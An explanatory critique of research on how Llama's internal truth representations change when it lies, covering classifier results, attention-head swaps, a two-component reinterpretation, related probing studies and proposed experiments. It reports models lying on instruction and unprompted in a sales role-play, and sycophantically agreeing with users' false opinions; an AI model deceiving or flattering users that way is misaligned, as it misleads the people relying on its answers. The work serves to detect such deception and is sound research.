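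In the paper's example, the paths of an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed lie about the same statement start close together. They separate at about layer 9, where the cosine between the factuality directions also begins to fall. The close start is expected because in Llama, prompts that end in the same token start from the same vector.

Failed lies stay close to successful lies along the direction for the instruction, and close to honest answers along the direction for success. They match neither group along the direction from false to true.

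A simple classifier trained on these projections from all layers distinguished the three kinds of answer with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. When Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the system prompts, accuracy on those was 77%, so the classifier doesn't depend entirely on the wording of particular prompts.

However, a classifier should easily beat guessing here, because all honest answers come from one fixed prompt that it can learn to recognise. If the three classes are equally large, a classifier that always recognised the honest prompt and guessed between successful and failed lies would score 67%. On the same assumptions, a classifier with 90% overall accuracy would distinguish successful from failed lies 85% of the time, and one with 77% would do so only about 66% of the time. The paper doesn't give separate figures for each class.

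Yang and colleagues also tested lies that no instruction asks for. In one scenario, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman who must make the cars sound appealing, and a customer asks whether the rigged emissions test was an accident. The model sometimes lies and sometimes doesn't, and a third set of prompts tells it to be honest. The factuality directions turned here too. The classifier's accuracy within and between the two settings was:

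| Trained on | Tested on explicit lying | Tested on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit lying | 90% | 68% |
| Role-play | 76% | 82% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the patterns generalise because both transfer results are well above 33%. But if the honest control is also easy to recognise in role-play, 68% is no better than guessing whether the model lied. The 76% in the other direction is more convincing, but under the same assumption, successful and failed lies would be told apart only 64% of the time.

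These figures also don't show that the paths could give early warning of a lie, because the classifier uses all layers, and the last ones contain the answer the model is about to give. Training it on only the first 12 layers would test whether the outcome is predictable by that point.

### Swapping attention heads

To find out which parts of Llama produce the lie, Yang and colleagues ran it on an honest prompt and replaced the output of selected attention heads with their average output from lying runs. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. For each replacement, they measured how much the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changed. They also measured the rotation score between the altered run and the normal honest run, as a share of the score for a full lying run.

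Most heads had little or no effect when replaced singly, and the few that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15. Replacing a handful of the most effective heads together recovered most of the change in the answer, and the factuality direction turned with it. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

This result suggests that rotation and lying have a common cause, because the same heads affect both. Yang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't show that rotation causes lying. If they averaged the replacement over true and false statements alike, it contains no information about any particular statement, so the heads can only pass on the instruction to lie. Later layers must then combine that instruction with whether the statement is true to get the wrong answer.

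But the turn begins at about layer 9, four layers before most of these heads, so something else must start it, perhaps many heads with small effects.

Two other studies found that the instruction takes effect at a similar depth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested the same Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The average features under truthful and deceptive instructions moved apart most sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. These averages include both true and false statements, so they show where the instruction affects the states rather than a change in how the model represents truth. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that a signal for lying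 was minimal up to layer 10, varied a lot between layers 10 and 15, and was strong from layer 15 to layer 30.

### Is it a rotation?

According to Yang and colleagues, the model first retrieves the fact, then transforms its representation to follow the instruction. The curve could arise without any change to the representation of truth, although the word "rotation" suggests that this representation turns.

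Suppose, as an inference that the paper doesn't make, that each layer's factuality direction has two components at right angles to each other. One, of length $a$, represents whether the statement is true. The other, of length $b$, represents the answer that the model plans to give. Under the honest instruction, true statements go with the answer "True", so the direction is $(a, b)$. Under the lying instruction, they go with "False", so it is $(a, -b)$. The cosine between the two is

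$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Early in the network the model hasn't planned an answer yet, so $b$ is 0 and the cosine is 1. As $b$ grows, the cosine falls:

| $b$ compared with $a$ | Cosine | Angle | Rotation score from a start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| Half | 0.6 | 53° | 0.4 |
| Equal | 0 | 90° | 1 |
| 1.62 times | −0.45 | 117° | 1.45 |
| 3 times | −0.8 | 143° | 1.8 |

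Here the truth component keeps its length and direction at every layer, while the component for the planned answer grows. The planned-answer component only has to become about 1.6 times as large as the truth component to match the average score for lying.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because the model's last state before it answers has to favour "True" or "False", and the two instructions require opposite words for the same statement. Marks and Tegmark found that applying the output layer directly to such late states gives words like "true" and "TRUE". The early start at layer 9 is therefore more informative than the reversal at the end.

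A two-dimensional PCA plot could show the direction from false to true reversing completely even if the truth component persists. With four groups of states (true and false statements under each instruction), the two directions of largest variance may be the instruction and the planned answer. PCA would then drop the truth component, and the false-to-true directions under the two instructions would look exactly opposite even when their cosine in the full space is only −0.45.

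The spatial task can't distinguish between the two explanations either, because the answer for Bob is always the opposite of the one for Alice. A component for the planned word "left" or "right" would produce the same curve.

Marks and Tegmark earlier proposed a similar two-component explanation for LLaMA-2-13B. They found that the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the direction for negated statements in early layers, at a right angle to it later, and finally aligned with it, which is the reverse of the lying curve. They suggest that the model first represents how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. This association is positively correlated with truth in plain statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively correlated with it in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China". They suggest that later layers then add a component for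 truth, which has the same sign for both kinds of statement.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula for states at a single layer. With the instruction in place of negation, it becomes

$$\hat h = \mu + \tau\, t + \tau s\, u$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is 1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the lying one. The vector $\mu$ is the average state under the given instruction, $t$ is the truth component, and $u$ is the planned answer. The honest factuality direction is then $2(t+u)$ and the lying one $2(t-u)$.

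### Evidence that the truth component survives

Neither the appendices to *Representations in Motion* nor the class-separation test distinguishes truth from the planned answer. The test trains a separate probe for each instruction to tell true statements from false ones. Under the lying instruction, the planned answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe can succeed by detecting the planned answer and reversing it.

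The failed lies, where the model answers truthfully despite the instruction, come closest to testing the two-component explanation. The planned answer shouldn't flip in these cases, so the explanation predicts a cosine near 1 and a score near 0. The reported score is 1.03, which corresponds to about a right angle. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, and also against the idea that the turn produces the lie, since the model still told the truth. Both conclusions are weak because the score comes from only six prompts and is not far above the hallucination control's 0.88.

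Long and colleagues argue that the factual signal survives under deceptive instructions and that later layers change the answer. Their evidence is that probes predict the model's answer well under every instruction, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the same objection applies. Even a single probe that predicted the answer under all three instructions would be tracking the planned answer rather than the fact. They acknowledge that they ran no causal test.

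Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on simple true and false statements and applied it at layer 12 to role-play answers from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. It distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 truthful answers with 94% accuracy. This shows that a signal for truth was available after the model had lied, but not that it was there while the model planned the lie. The researchers recorded the state at the last token of the finished answer, when the model may simply have been evaluating the sentence it had just written.

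*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Manay Pandey, 2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 attention heads that responded most to false statements were also among the 15 that responded most to a user's wrong opinion. Setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (from 69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the model registers the error and agrees anyway. The result shows that the model can lose its resistance to the user without losing its ability to judge facts, but not that the states in late layers still contain the truth during a lie. The same test on Qwen3-8B is uninformative because its accuracy was already at chance (50%).

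The best evidence comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He accepts 25 + 41 = 76 and rejects the correct 66, but he also rejects 25 + 41 = 12, as Alice does. Bob's answers are therefore sometimes correct, not always the reverse of Alice's.

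Probes trained to predict Alice's answers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, even though the model answered those prompts incorrectly. They did so most reliably in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones. But when Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the correct labels in Bob's prompts, they found that the final layer still contained nearly as much information about the truth as it did for Alice. A probe ranked a random true example above a random false one with probability 0.862 for Bob and 0.867 for Alice.

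These models learned their errors in training, so the result may not carry over to a model that is told to lie in the prompt. But it shows that a model can give a wrong answer while its last layer still contains information about what is true.

### How to separate the two explanations

A first test needs only the states that Yang and colleagues already have. Half the sum of the honest and lying directions is the truth component, and half their difference is the planned answer. The test is to measure how long each component is across the layers, which the cosine does not give. Fitting the two components at one layer proves nothing, because any two directions of equal length can be split this way into parts at right angles.

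If the lying direction turns by 117 degrees while both directions keep their length, half the sum of the two directions shrinks to 52% of its original length. If the planned answer merely grows, half the sum keeps its length and each direction becomes 1.9 times as long. Because Llama's states lengthen with depth, one would have to measure these lengths relative to the spread of states within each group, and also check that half the sum still points along the factuality direction of the early layers.

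A new experiment could remove the planned word from the comparison. In half the prompts, the question would be whether the statement is true, and in the other half whether it is false, with "yes" or "no" as the answer:

| Statement | Question | Honest answer | Lying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Is it true? | Yes | No |
| True | Is it false? | No | Yes |
| False | Is it true? | No | Yes |
| False | Is it false? | Yes | No |

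Under either instruction, true and false statements now lead to "yes" equally often, so averaging over both questions cancels out the effect of the planned word. If the cosine between the honest and lying directions then stays near 1, the planned word produced the turn. If it still falls below 0, something closer to the meaning has reversed. This could be the truth component itself or a separate component for what the model is about to claim, which would reverse because lying about a true statement always means claiming that it is false.

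To distinguish those two, researchers would need a design like Mallen and colleagues', but with instructions in place of fine-tuning. For example, the prompt could tell the model to judge sums by Bob's rule. Researchers could then compare true and false sums that Bob rejects, so that the model makes the same claim about both. If the direction from the false sums to the true ones still matches the honest direction in late layers, the truth component is still present there.
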